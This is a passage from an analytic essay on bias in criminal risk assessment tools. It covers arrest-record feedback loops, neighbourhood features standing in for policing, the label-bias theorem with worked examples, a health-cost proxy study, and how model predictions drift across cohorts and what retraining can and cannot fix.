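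If being arrested makes people more likely to offend, a higher risk score after an arrest may be accurate. But earlier policing would then have caused part of that risk, and someone with the same initial tendencies in a lightly policed district would have a lower score.

A high risk score can also lengthen a person's record. It may lead a judge to detain them, and Lum and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrial detention led people to plead guilty who would otherwise have avoided conviction. A high score may also lead to closer supervision, which gives officers more opportunities to find violations. The PCRA includes an item for past supervision violations, so these violations can raise the person's next score.

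A randomized trial in Philadelphia tested part of this loop. The probation department used a model with 48 predictors, including criminal history and neighbourhood, to identify men at high risk of a serious offence. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of programme evaluations, the trial assigned 447 cases to intensive supervision and 385 to regular probation. Neither the supervising officers nor the probationers knew about the experiment. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) reports that the two groups were equally likely to reoffend, but that closer supervision led to more absconding, incarceration and probation violations.

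The definitions help to explain this result. Violations included missing treatment and failing to pay court costs. A probationer counted as a possible absconder after missing two scheduled contacts in a row, and someone with more appointments has more chances to miss them. The trial did not follow the men to their next risk assessment, so it does not show whether these events raised their later risk scores. That would depend on how the next tool counts them.

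Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, simulates how risk labels could affect later assessments of the same person. In the simplest version, everyone starts with a 50% probability of a high-risk label. After one high-risk label, the probability of another rises to two-thirds, and after one low-risk label it falls to one-third. Each later result has less influence, so chance in the first few rounds can leave two identical people with very different probabilities of a high-risk label. Laufer concludes that a bias too small to detect in a single test can produce visible differences between groups over time. The simulation assumes that labels affect future risk and does not establish how strong that effect is in practice.

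Predictive policing uses software and past crime records to decide where to send patrols, which can create a similar loop between patrols and arrests. Pollanen cites Lum and Isaac (2016), who show that such systems reproduce past over-policing when trained on arrest data, and Ensign and colleagues (2018), who examine the conditions under which the loop increases disparities.

### The case for using criminal history

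Skeem and Lowenkamp offer the most detailed defence of criminal history as a predictor. They studied 33,074 people under federal supervision, half black and half white, matched by age, sex and type of offence. Lowenkamp worked for the office of the federal courts that developed the PCRA. On its 18-point scale, black people scored 7.4 on average and white people 6.2. Criminal history accounted for 66% of this gap, and employment and education for another 28%. Among the criminal history items, prior arrests contributed the most.

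Their main test used later arrests for violent offences, because police have less discretion over these than over drug arrests. The AUC for criminal history was 0.71 for black people and 0.75 for white people, a difference that did not reach their strict threshold for statistical significance. Total scores also corresponded to similar rates of violent arrest in both groups. Among people rated as moderate risk, 16% of black people and 14% of white people were later arrested for a violent offence.

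Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the suggestion that biased records merely predict biased arrests. They point to the similar results for violent arrest, and note that the PCRA's other sections, such as employment and substance abuse, improve its predictions even after controlling for criminal history. They also cite studies in which comparable tools predicted offences that the people assessed, or others, had reported. These reports do not depend on an arrest, so the studies are strong evidence that risk scores contain real information about conduct.

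They also deny that criminal history is a "proxy for race", but under their narrow definition it would be one only if race were the stronger predictor and explained the link between criminal history and rearrest. In their data, criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did. A feature that isn't a proxy under this definition can still carry information about race or policing.

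### Why equal prediction does not settle the question

If policing stays the same, a biased record can predict later arrests equally well for everyone. For example, if one person offends half as often as another but is twice as likely to be arrested for each offence, both will have the same number of past and future arrests on average.

This explanation is less convincing when the outcome is violent arrest. If drug policing had lengthened black people's records but violent arrests were a fair measure of violence, black people should have had fewer violent arrests than white people with the same score. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that they had slightly more. Perhaps the records were not much inflated, the chance of arrest for violence was also unequal, or the score missed other causes of violence that differed between the groups. Arrest data alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

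Grunwald (2024), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Records*, compared arrest records with self-reported offences in Pathways to Desistance, a long-term study of young people who had committed serious offences. Among participants with the same number of arrests, black participants had committed an estimated 53% fewer property offences, 30% fewer violent offences, 23% fewer drug offences and 56% fewer offences of driving under the influence than white participants. Hispanic participants had committed an estimated 19% fewer drug offences and 46% fewer offences of driving under the influence than white participants with the same number of arrests. These results suggest that the same record can overstate the past offending of black people relative to white people, including for violent offences.

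Self-reports can also be wrong, and if black participants were less willing to admit offences, the comparison would exaggerate the bias. Grunwald tested for this and found little evidence of it, except possibly for drug trafficking. The participants were also much younger than the people in the PCRA study, whose average age was 39, so the percentages may not apply to that older group. The dissertation *Perpetuating Disadvantage* found more mixed results in a national survey of young Americans. Some racial differences in records remained after accounting for self-reported delinquency, but individual risk factors and socioeconomic status explained much of them.

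Other sections of the PCRA improve its predictions, which shows that the tool contains more than a count of past arrests, but not that an arrest represents the same amount of offending for black and white people. The studies of self-reported offending come closer to testing this, but they would need to compare black and white people with the same record, as Grunwald did. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the research in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* and found that most tests for racial bias in these tools treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. Few studies have tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce.

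## Neighbourhood and other features that stand in for policing

A tool that uses no arrest records could still give higher scores to people in heavily policed places. Postcode, housing and employment partly predict how often a person encounters the police, and a model that predicts rearrest will use that information.

### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the probability of rearrest depends on a feature x, such as living in a certain postcode, and on policing intensity u, which the data do not record:

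rearrest = a + b·x + c·u + random variation

Suppose also that u is higher by k, on average, for each unit of x. A developer who fits a linear model with x alone will, given enough data, get

weight on x = b + c × k

The weight equals the feature's own effect plus an extra term, which is the effect of policing on rearrest (c) multiplied by the amount that policing changes with the feature (k). The extra term is zero only if policing has no effect on rearrest (c = 0) or does not vary with the feature (k = 0).

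Suppose the residents of a postcode offend no more than people elsewhere, so b = 0, but police search them two more times a year on average. Each search adds 4 percentage points to the probability of rearrest, so the model gives the postcode a weight of 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 points. If the data recorded searches, the postcode's weight would be 0.

With housing and employment, b is probably not zero. People who sleep rough or in hostels spend more time in public, where officers can see and search them, but unstable housing may also lead to offending. If unstable housing adds 3 points through conduct and 1.5 searches a year, its weight is 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9 points. If a job removes 3 points through conduct and one search a year because its holder is indoors all day, its weight is −3 − 4 × 1 = −7 points. The developer sees only these totals, not the separate contributions of conduct and searches. Ceccon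 and colleagues note that policing and arrests tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which is a reason to expect k to differ from zero for most features associated with poverty.

When a model has several features, each feature's k is the change in policing with that feature while the others stay constant. Features that carry the same information share the extra weight. If the developer drops postcode, k usually rises for housing and employment, and some of postcode's weight moves to them.

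Postcode can also stand in for a missing variable that affects conduct, such as a shortage of drug treatment nearby, and the extra weight on postcode then improves predictions of reoffending. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which studies models that score applicants, points out that omitted variables can bias a model even when its labels are correct, and that in practice the results often look the same as those of label bias. In a risk-assessment tool, a single weight on postcode combines any effect the neighbourhood has on conduct with any effect of policing there.

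### Why removing race does not stop the leak

Yang and Dobbie (2020) report in *Equal Protection under Algorithms* that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude race, and that many also exclude employment and education. They distinguish the direct effect of race, which arises when race is an input, from its proxy effects, which arise through inputs that correlate with race. Excluding race removes only the direct effect, and they find that nearly all inputs correlate with race.

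In the earlier example, 30% of each group reoffend, but unequal chances of arrest produce rearrest rates of 12% in group A and 18% in group B. Suppose the groups are equally large and the chances of arrest do not depend on where people live. Four-fifths of group B live in the east of the city and four-fifths of group A in the west. A model that includes group membership and postcode reproduces the two rates and puts no weight on postcode.

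Now the developer deletes group membership. The share of residents who belong to group B is 60 percentage points higher in the east, so the formula gives the postcode a weight of 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 points. Everyone in the east scores 16.8% and everyone in the west 13.2%. On average, group B scores 16.1% and group A 13.9%, so the gap has shrunk from 6 points to about 2. Members of group A who live in the east score 16.8%, although only 12% of them are rearrested. Each further feature that helps to predict group membership would move the gap back towards 6 points.

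If policing depends on the district and not on the person, deleting group membership from the model's inputs does not change its predictions. Suppose police arrest 60% of all reoffenders in the east and 40% in the west. The model then predicts 18% in the east and 12% in the west, and gives group membership no weight. The average prediction is 16.8% for group B and 13.2% for group A with or without that input.

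Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recount ProPublica's finding that black defendants had higher COMPAS scores than other defendants of similar age, gender and criminal history. If race is not an input, the difference must come through other answers in the assessment, though some of those answers may reflect real differences in risk. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* found that, in New York City's pretrial system, nearly all commonly used algorithms include variables that correlate with race. In an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus similarly note that deleting ethnic origin from a parole model still leaves the count of previous offences in it. According to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, experts now broadly agree that blinding a model to race does not prevent discriminatory effects, and doing so can make them harder to detect.

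*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes how an auditor can test whether one feature is standing in for another. The auditor fits the model with and without the suspected missing variable and compares the weights on the proxy. In the first version of the example, adding group membership cuts the weight on postcode from 3.6 points to zero, so postcode was standing in for the group. The test works less well when two features predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights, would give each feature half the weight, and the auditor could then call either one a proxy for the other.

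Policing intensity can't be added to the model because nobody recorded it. The test on race can also mislead. In the example, it ends with a model that puts no weight on postcode and appears free of proxies, even though the 6-point gap between the groups comes entirely from policing.

### The same record in two neighbourhoods

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that an extra feature can do harm when a model predicts a proxy label. Adding neighbourhood, for example, can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime. Many developers overlook this because they assume that a model will ignore a feature if it's useless.

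One argument starts from the premise that where policing is heavier, people build up the same record with fewer offences. If conduct is the same in two neighbourhoods and a person from each has the same number of past arrests, the one under heavier policing is likely to commit fewer offences in future but is more likely to be arrested.

It may seem odd that both can be true, so here is an example. In each of two districts, half of the people commit 50 minor offences a year and the other half commit 10. The chance of arrest for each offence is 2% in the first district and 4% in the second. Consider only the people with exactly one arrest last year:

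| | Chance of arrest 2% | Chance of arrest 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are frequent offenders | 69% | 49% |
| Average offences next year | 38 | 30 |
| Average arrests next year | 0.75 | 1.2 |

A tool given each person's district would correctly predict more arrests in the second group. A court that read the prediction as a forecast of offending would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

Future arrests differ between the two districts, even for people with the same record, because one year's arrests are a noisy measure of how often a person offends. If records were very long and people never changed, people with the same record would have the same number of future arrests on average in both districts. Those in the more heavily policed district would commit half as many offences but be twice as likely to be arrested for each one, so knowing the district would not improve a prediction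 of arrest.

### The causal diagram and the theorem

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues draw the argument as a diagram with five variables. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behaviour in an earlier and a later period, and A₀ and A₁ are arrests in the same periods. Arrows run from neighbourhood to behaviour, from neighbourhood to arrests, and from behaviour to arrests. In each period,

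B = βZ + random variation

A = αZ + γB + random variation

Here α is the effect of policing on arrests for a given level of behaviour, β is the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. δ is how strongly the part of behaviour unrelated to neighbourhood persists from one period to the next. A tool can use Z, A₀ and A₁, but nobody observes B₀ or B₁. The model has no arrow from earlier arrests to later behaviour, so it leaves out the possibility that an arrest makes later offending more likely. Prins found evidence of such an effect.

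The theorem is more general than the diagram. Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the proxy label. A simple model predicts Y′ from the features X, and a complex model predicts it from X and Z together. Call the complex model's prediction Ŷ. The mean squared error of the complex model on the true outcome, minus that of the simple model, is

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together measure how much Z improves predictions of the proxy, and this amount is never negative. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions have higher values of the true outcome. If they do not, the whole expression is positive and adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse. If they do, the relationship must still be strong enough to outweigh the first two terms. A feature that greatly improves predictions of arrest is therefore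 worth including only if it is also a good guide to behaviour.

This condition applies to a single feature, Z, that enters the model linearly. If Z rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome among people with the same X, or the reverse, leaving Z out reduces the error on the true outcome. The same holds if Z has no correlation with the true outcome among those people.

In the diagram, neighbourhood always rises with later arrests among people with the same number of past arrests. When β = 0, its covariance with later behaviour among those people is negative (−αγδ). This is because past arrests are a collider, a variable with two causes, and for a fixed number of arrests, more of one cause implies less of the other.

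The usual advice to include every available feature holds when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding features never makes predictions of the true outcome worse on average.

### The model with numbers

The paper sets α = γ = δ = 0.4 and gives every variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a prediction of 0 for everyone has a squared error of 1. With β = 0, the appendix equations give these covariances:

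- Past arrests and neighbourhood: α = 0.4, and the same for later arrests and neighbourhood
- Past and later arrests: α² + γ²δ = 0.224
- Past arrests and later behaviour: γδ = 0.16
- Neighbourhood and later behaviour: 0

From these, ordinary regression gives the following predictions and errors.

| Prediction | Error on later arrests | Error on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
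| Arrest model without neighbourhood: 0.224·A₀ | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Arrest model with neighbourhood: 0.076·A₀ + 0.370·Z | 0.835 | 1.140 |
| Best predictor of behaviour: 0.190·A₀ − 0.076·Z | 1.006 | 0.970 |

Adding neighbourhood reduces the error in predicting arrests by 0.115 but raises the error in predicting behaviour by 0.162, which makes the complex model less accurate on behaviour than predicting the average for everyone. The theorem also gives an increase of 0.162, the sum of 0.115 for the improvement on arrests and 0.047 because the predictions move in the wrong direction among people with the same record.

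The best predictor of behaviour gives policing a small negative weight, to discount records built up under heavier enforcement. But when it is tested against arrests, its error is 1.006, which makes it look worse than having no predictor, so a developer who could validate only against arrests would reject it.

Squared error depends partly on the size of the predictions, but a court may care only about ranking people correctly. Including neighbourhood also makes the ranking worse, lowering the correlation between prediction and behaviour from 0.16 to 0.03.

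A medical example shows that such a correction can work in practice. A clinical risk score used family history, which health records captured less completely for black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) reports that the version without race underpredicted black participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration and raised the black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The health record understated risk for black patients, whereas a record built up under heavy policing overstates past offending. In both cases, the model needs information about how the record was produced to interpret it correctly. The clinical model could learn the right adjustment because its outcome did not have the same fault as its input. When a model is trained on arrests, the outcome does share that fault, and the model learns a weight of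 +0.370 when the right weight is −0.076.

The assumption that β = 0 is extreme, since neighbourhoods may well differ in conduct. As β rises, neighbourhood becomes a better guide to behaviour:

| β | Error on behaviour without neighbourhood | Error on behaviour with neighbourhood | Weight on policing in the arrest model | Best weight for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 0.37 | −0.08 |
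| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The simple model performs better until β reaches about 0.38. The sign condition holds only up to about 0.09, so it misses many of the cases in which including neighbourhood does harm. Between 0.09 and 0.38, the arrest model's weight on policing has the right sign but is too large. In this linear model, including neighbourhood helps only when that weight is less than twice its correct value. If only ranking matters, the simple model performs better only until β reaches about 0.28.

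Predictions remain biased when the model leaves out neighbourhood, because past arrests still carry information about policing. With β = 0, predictions for people in neighbourhoods policed one standard deviation more than average are too high by an average of 0.40 if the model includes neighbourhood and 0.09 if it doesn't. Mikhaeil and colleagues rework the same example and also find that both regressions err systematically by neighbourhood. They avoid these errors with a measurement model, which describes statistically how behaviour produces arrests, but this approach needs good prior knowledge of β and γ.

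### A test with simulated reoffending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether the pattern appears in more realistic data, using 25,918 felony arrests of black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on real rearrests. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately large number of arrests.

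The data contained no measure of reoffending, so they simulated it. They assigned each person a probability of committing a new offence using the formula

P(new offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. They chose the other numbers to resemble a regression of real rearrests on age and past arrests, and varied ρ. For a 30-year-old with one past arrest, the formula gives 31% outside the high-policing areas. Inside them, it gives 21% if ρ is −0.5 and 43% if ρ is 0.5.

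The simple model had the higher AUC on simulated reoffending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. This extends the argument from squared error to AUC and from simulated people to real criminal records, but the offences were still simulated. The test shows which model is better under each assumption about ρ, but gives no evidence of its value in that county. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), a summary for general readers, presents the test as a real-world case study without mentioning the simulation.

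The location variable is also a rough measure of policing. A district may have many arrests because it has many police, a lot of crime, or both. The variable records where the arrest took place, and people do not always offend near home.

### Health spending as a proxy for health

In medicine, researchers have been able to check a proxy against something much closer to the true outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied commercial software that selects patients for extra help with complex health problems. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and used the result as a measure of need.

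The study compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The scores were well calibrated as a forecast of costs. In the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Tests such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

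Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, work and distrust of doctors keep some people from getting care. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated black patients' needs. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

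They then trained new models on different outcomes, again without race. The highest-risk group was 14.1% black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. This difference came from the choice of outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the effect of removing features, using a public, synthetic version of these data that follows the original patterns. Both of their models predicted future costs. The complex one had 150 predictors, including past costs and demographics, and the simple one had only the 128 that described current health. They checked each model against whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, using the simple model led to more patients with high needs and more black patients being enrolled.

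This is the strongest evidence that removing features can improve predictions of a true outcome, because the researchers did not have to invent that outcome. Which chronic diseases appear in hospital records still depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, but the laboratory results support the same conclusion. The finding applies only partly to criminal justice. Without past costs, the simple health model still had direct information about illness, whereas the simple criminal justice model had to rely on past arrests, because no dataset of court cases contains a comparably direct measure of offending.

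### A correlation that nobody can observe

To use the sign condition, a developer needs to know how neighbourhood correlates with later arrests and with later offending among people with the same values for the other features. Anyone with the data can calculate the correlation with arrests, but the correlation with offending cannot be calculated from court and police records.

Some research suggests that α is above zero for certain offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in particular areas led to higher arrest rates for black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study they cite used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how fast people drove. Neither finding shows how strongly neighbourhood is related to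 offending in general. Police also send patrols to places with more reported crime, which would tend to make β positive.

The size of α matters as much as the size of β. The crossover at 0.38 comes from setting α, γ and δ to 0.4, the paper's illustrative value. If policing had a quarter of that effect on arrests (α = 0.1), the same equations would give a crossover of about 0.08, and even a weak link between neighbourhood and conduct would justify including neighbourhood. Whether to include it could therefore depend on the offence. The case for leaving neighbourhood out is fairly strong for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for robbery, which victims usually report.

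Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample where possible, and otherwise simulating it under a wide range of plausible assumptions. They are most wary of features that have no obvious direct connection with risk. Mikhaeil and colleagues are more pessimistic about crime, and argue that predicting it from arrests always depends on prior assumptions that nobody can test.

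Leaving neighbourhood out assumes that β is small compared with α. A developer who validates against arrests will not notice that whether to include neighbourhood depends on β, because in this model neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest whatever the value of β.

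## What happens when policing changes over time

Policing varies over time as well as between places. A model's weights come from the arrests of a particular period, so a court that uses the model ten years later assesses new people with weights that reflect the earlier period's policing.

Suppose 30% of released people reoffend and police arrest 60% of those who do, so the model predicts a rearrest rate of 18%. The city then cuts back on patrols and searches, and the chance that someone who reoffends is arrested falls to 40%. The rearrest rate is now 12%, but the model still predicts 18%, which is 50% too high. The same error would appear if policing stayed constant and the share of people who reoffend fell from 30% to 20%. An agency could not tell from new arrests alone which change had caused the error.

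### Models trained on an earlier generation

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of error in Chicago. It matched 1,057 people from a long-term study, which began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of the city's children, to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) commented on the paper in the same journal.

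Montana and colleagues trained models on the older cohort, born between 1979 and 1988, to predict whether a person would be arrested at least once between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to the younger cohort, born in the mid-1990s. The basic model was a logistic regression with six features: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. A larger model had 35 features and used the lasso, which shrinks weights to keep the model from fitting noise.

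| | Basic model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction in younger cohort | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |

The calibration slope compares actual arrests with predicted probabilities, and a slope of 1 means that they agree. With a slope of 0.53, people with a predicted probability of 40% have an actual arrest rate of about 21%. The predictions are therefore 89% too high, since 1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89. Other methods, including random forests, gave similar results.

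The larger model's AUC hardly fell, so a developer who monitored only AUC could miss a 56% error in the level of risk. That error matters when a court acts on a fixed probability. If the threshold for closer supervision were 30%, the basic model would flag people whose actual probability of arrest was 16%. The error matters less to an agency that gives 100 programme places to the highest scorers, provided the ranking is right.

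Montana and colleagues tested the ranking by training a second set of models on the younger cohort. On average, only 53% of the people whom the older cohort's models placed in the highest-risk quarter were also placed there by the younger cohort's models. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64% across eight combinations of method and features; chance alone would give 25%. Different methods trained on the older cohort overlapped by 65% to 98%, and the researchers concluded that social change explained the difference. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of social change, because those methods were all trained on the same people. Models trained on two separate samples of this size would disagree more often even if society had not changed. The evidence that the models misjudged the level of risk is stronger.

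The models overpredicted in all three racial groups studied (black, Latino, and white and other participants combined). The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 for the basic model and from 0.56 to 0.70 for the larger one. Montana and colleagues therefore treat "cohort bias" as distinct from racial bias. The two can still add up. If two groups have actual arrest rates of 10% and 20%, overpredicting both by 50% gives 15% and 30%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 15.

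Unlike most tools courts use, these models leave out the criminal record. When Montana and colleagues added an indicator for arrest at age 17 or 18 and predicted arrest from 19 to 24, the slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, so the models still overpredicted arrest by about 67% and 35%. A version with a longer arrest history and a shorter prediction period gave similar results. But all of these tests used a sample of the general population, and Montana and colleagues say researchers still need to repeat them on people who already have an arrest or conviction.

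### Why adjusting the overall level is not enough

The simplest correction is to lower every score by the same amount or proportion, but this works only if each feature keeps the same relationship with arrest. In the Chicago data, that relationship changed for several features. Positive weights in this table raise the predicted probability of arrest, and negative weights lower it.

| Feature | Weight when trained on older cohort | Weight when trained on younger cohort |
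|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family received welfare | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Caregiver was single | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Caregiver was a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |

The weights for sex and self-control hardly changed. The changes for single and immigrant caregivers were too large to attribute to chance, while the evidence for a change in the welfare weight was weaker. Montana and colleagues caution that which weights change depends on the other features in the model, so it would be a mistake to base a theory on the change in any one weight.

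A change in policing can produce this pattern, because it alters the extra weight on any feature that stands in for policing. Suppose residents of one postcode average three police searches a year, residents of another average one, and both groups behave the same way. If the probability of rearrest is 8% plus 4 percentage points for each search, the rates are 20% and 12%. If the police then halve searches everywhere, the rates fall to 14% and 10%.

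The old model is now 6 points too high in the first postcode and 2 points too high in the second. If the postcodes are the same size, subtracting 4 points from every score makes the average correct. But the scores become 16% and 8%, which is still 2 points too high in the first postcode and now 2 points too low in the second. To correct both, a developer would have to halve the weight on postcode.

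### How much of the change came from policing

Arrests in Chicago fell steeply between the two cohorts, especially for offences where police have the most discretion. In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, an essay for the magazine Vital City, Sampson (2026) writes that drug arrests fell by 90% and disorder arrests by nearly 100% between 1995 and 2020. In a public conversation two months later, which Vital City published as *Does When We're Born Make Us Who We Are?*, Sampson gave lower figures of about 75% "in some areas" for drug arrests and about 90% for disorder arrests.

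An earlier study of the same participants by Neil and Sampson tried to separate the causes of the difference between the cohorts. Changes in law enforcement explained about half of it, according to Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates?* (2021). Montana and colleagues also cite that study as finding that policing and criminal behaviour contributed roughly equally. If the same split applies to their own models, policing would account for nine or ten of the 19 percentage points in the case where the basic model predicts 40% and the actual rate is 21%.

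The types of arrest offer a rough check. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, sorted the participants into groups with low, medium and high numbers of arrests, and reported arrest rates for each. Multiplying those rates by the size of each group gives approximate figures for arrests between the ages of 17 and 24:

| Type of charge | Arrests per 100 people, older cohort | Arrests per 100 people, younger cohort | Fall |
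|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 35 | 11 | 68% |
| Property | 27 | 15 | 46% |
| Violence | 20 | 14 | 31% |
| Other | 50 | 33 | 35% |
| All arrests | 116 | 61 | 47% |

The rows add up to more than the total because one arrest can involve several types of charge. Drug arrests fell furthest and account for roughly 40% of the overall difference. These arrests were concentrated in a small group. Among people with many arrests, the older cohort averaged 3.7 drug arrests each and the younger cohort 1.3, while their rates for other offences were similar.

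Yet Montana and colleagues found nearly the same overprediction when they left out drug arrests. This does not rule out drug policing as a cause, because their outcome was whether a person had any arrest, and many people with a drug arrest probably had another kind as well. If so, removing drug arrests would reduce the number of arrests by much more than the number of people with at least one arrest. The test also leaves in other arrests that depend on police discretion. The "other" category in the table is mostly traffic offences, breaches of local ordinances and warrants.

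The falls in arrests for violence and property offences are harder to explain by policing alone, because victims report many of them. There is also direct evidence that conduct and surroundings changed. The younger participants were less likely to use a firearm or witness gun violence (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Exposure to lead, which can harm children's development, also fell, most sharply in the poorest communities. Sampson told Vital City that 70% to 80% of children in some Chicago neighbourhoods had once had elevated blood lead levels, and that higher levels in the infant cohort were associated with more antisocial behaviour later. Neil and colleagues add that neighbourhoods were regenerating and that young people were spending less unstructured time together.

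Even the fall in drug arrests may not be entirely due to policing. In the Vital City conversation, Sampson says the profits of drug dealing collapsed in the South Bronx, so fewer young people had a reason to enter the trade. But national figures suggest that enforcement mattered a great deal. *Why America's prisons are shrinking and racial gaps are closing* (2026), a talk abstract from the University of Iowa, reports that prison admissions for drug offences fell between 2000 and 2019 with little evidence of a decline in drug use. For violent and property offences, it attributes the fall in imprisonment almost entirely to lower rates of recorded crime.

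An estimate of about half is therefore plausible for Chicago, but no one measured each cohort's chance of arrest directly. The share could be quite different in a city where policing changed less or crime changed more.

Whatever the cause, year of birth mattered as much to a person's chance of arrest as some of the traits that risk assessments try to measure. *Marked by Time*, Sampson's 2026 book about the Chicago study, reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Low self-control still predicted arrest within each cohort, but the probability of arrest for people with low self-control had changed between cohorts.

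### What retraining can fix

Retraining a model on recent cases updates both its overall level and its weights. Montana and colleagues call frequent updates the most straightforward remedy, and say that tools commonly go 10 years, or even more than 15, without one. Their example is a tool built in 2003 to predict whether defendants would miss court, which New York City's Criminal Justice Agency used without an update until 2020. By then the tool was assessing some defendants who had been small children when its training data were collected. Sampson now regards New York as a leader in updating its tools.

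Even a newly trained tool is somewhat out of date. If it predicts rearrest within two years, a developer working at the end of 2026 can train it only on people released by the end of 2024. Using only the latest cases also leaves less data, which makes the tool's weights less precise. Montana and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps older cases but counts them for less. If a case's influence halved every three years, one from six years ago would count a quarter as much as a new one. They did not test this method, and the right rate would depend on how quickly policing and conduct were changing.

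They also suggest adding measures of the social changes that affect a whole cohort. They tried neighbourhood data from different ages, such as poverty rates and home ownership, but it did not reduce the overprediction. A measure of policing might do better, but their data did not include one.

Models still need updates after crime and arrests stop falling. Montana and colleagues point out that many of the trends in their data have since levelled off or reversed. A model trained when arrests were rare will underpredict them if police start making more. Scores may also drift at different rates for different groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of models that predict complications after surgery, found that over ten years of drift, some gaps between groups stayed the same while others widened or narrowed. One pneumonia model became less accurate for men over time, which narrowed the gap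 between men and women and would have looked like an improvement to anyone measuring only the gap.

### What retraining leaves in place

Retraining makes a tool match recent arrests rather than recent offending. In the example at the start of this section, where only policing changed, retraining would lower the score from 18% to 12%. The new score would correctly predict rearrest but would be further from the actual reoffending rate of 30%.

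The effect on fairness depends on how policing has changed. Take groups A and B from the earlier examples, where 30% of each reoffend but the chances of arrest are 40% and 60%:

| Change in policing | Score for A after retraining | Score for B after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% |
| Chance of arrest halves in both groups | 6% | 9% |
| Chance of arrest in B falls to 40% | 12% | 12% |
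| Chance of arrest in B rises to 80% | 12% | 24% |

When the chance of arrest halves for everyone, retraining restores calibration, but group B still scores 50% higher. Retraining removes the disparity only if policing has become equal. If police have focused more on group B, the old tool would be a less biased measure of reoffending than a retrained one. Sampson's warning that "updating alone cannot solve the problem" is about the changing relationship between risk factors and arrest, but it applies here too.

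Retraining a risk assessment tool does not change people's criminal records. Suppose the chance of arrest for each minor offence was 4% when a 40-year-old was young but has been 2% for a 22-year-old. Two prior arrests then correspond to about 50 offences for the older person and 100 for the younger one, but add the same number of points to both risk scores.

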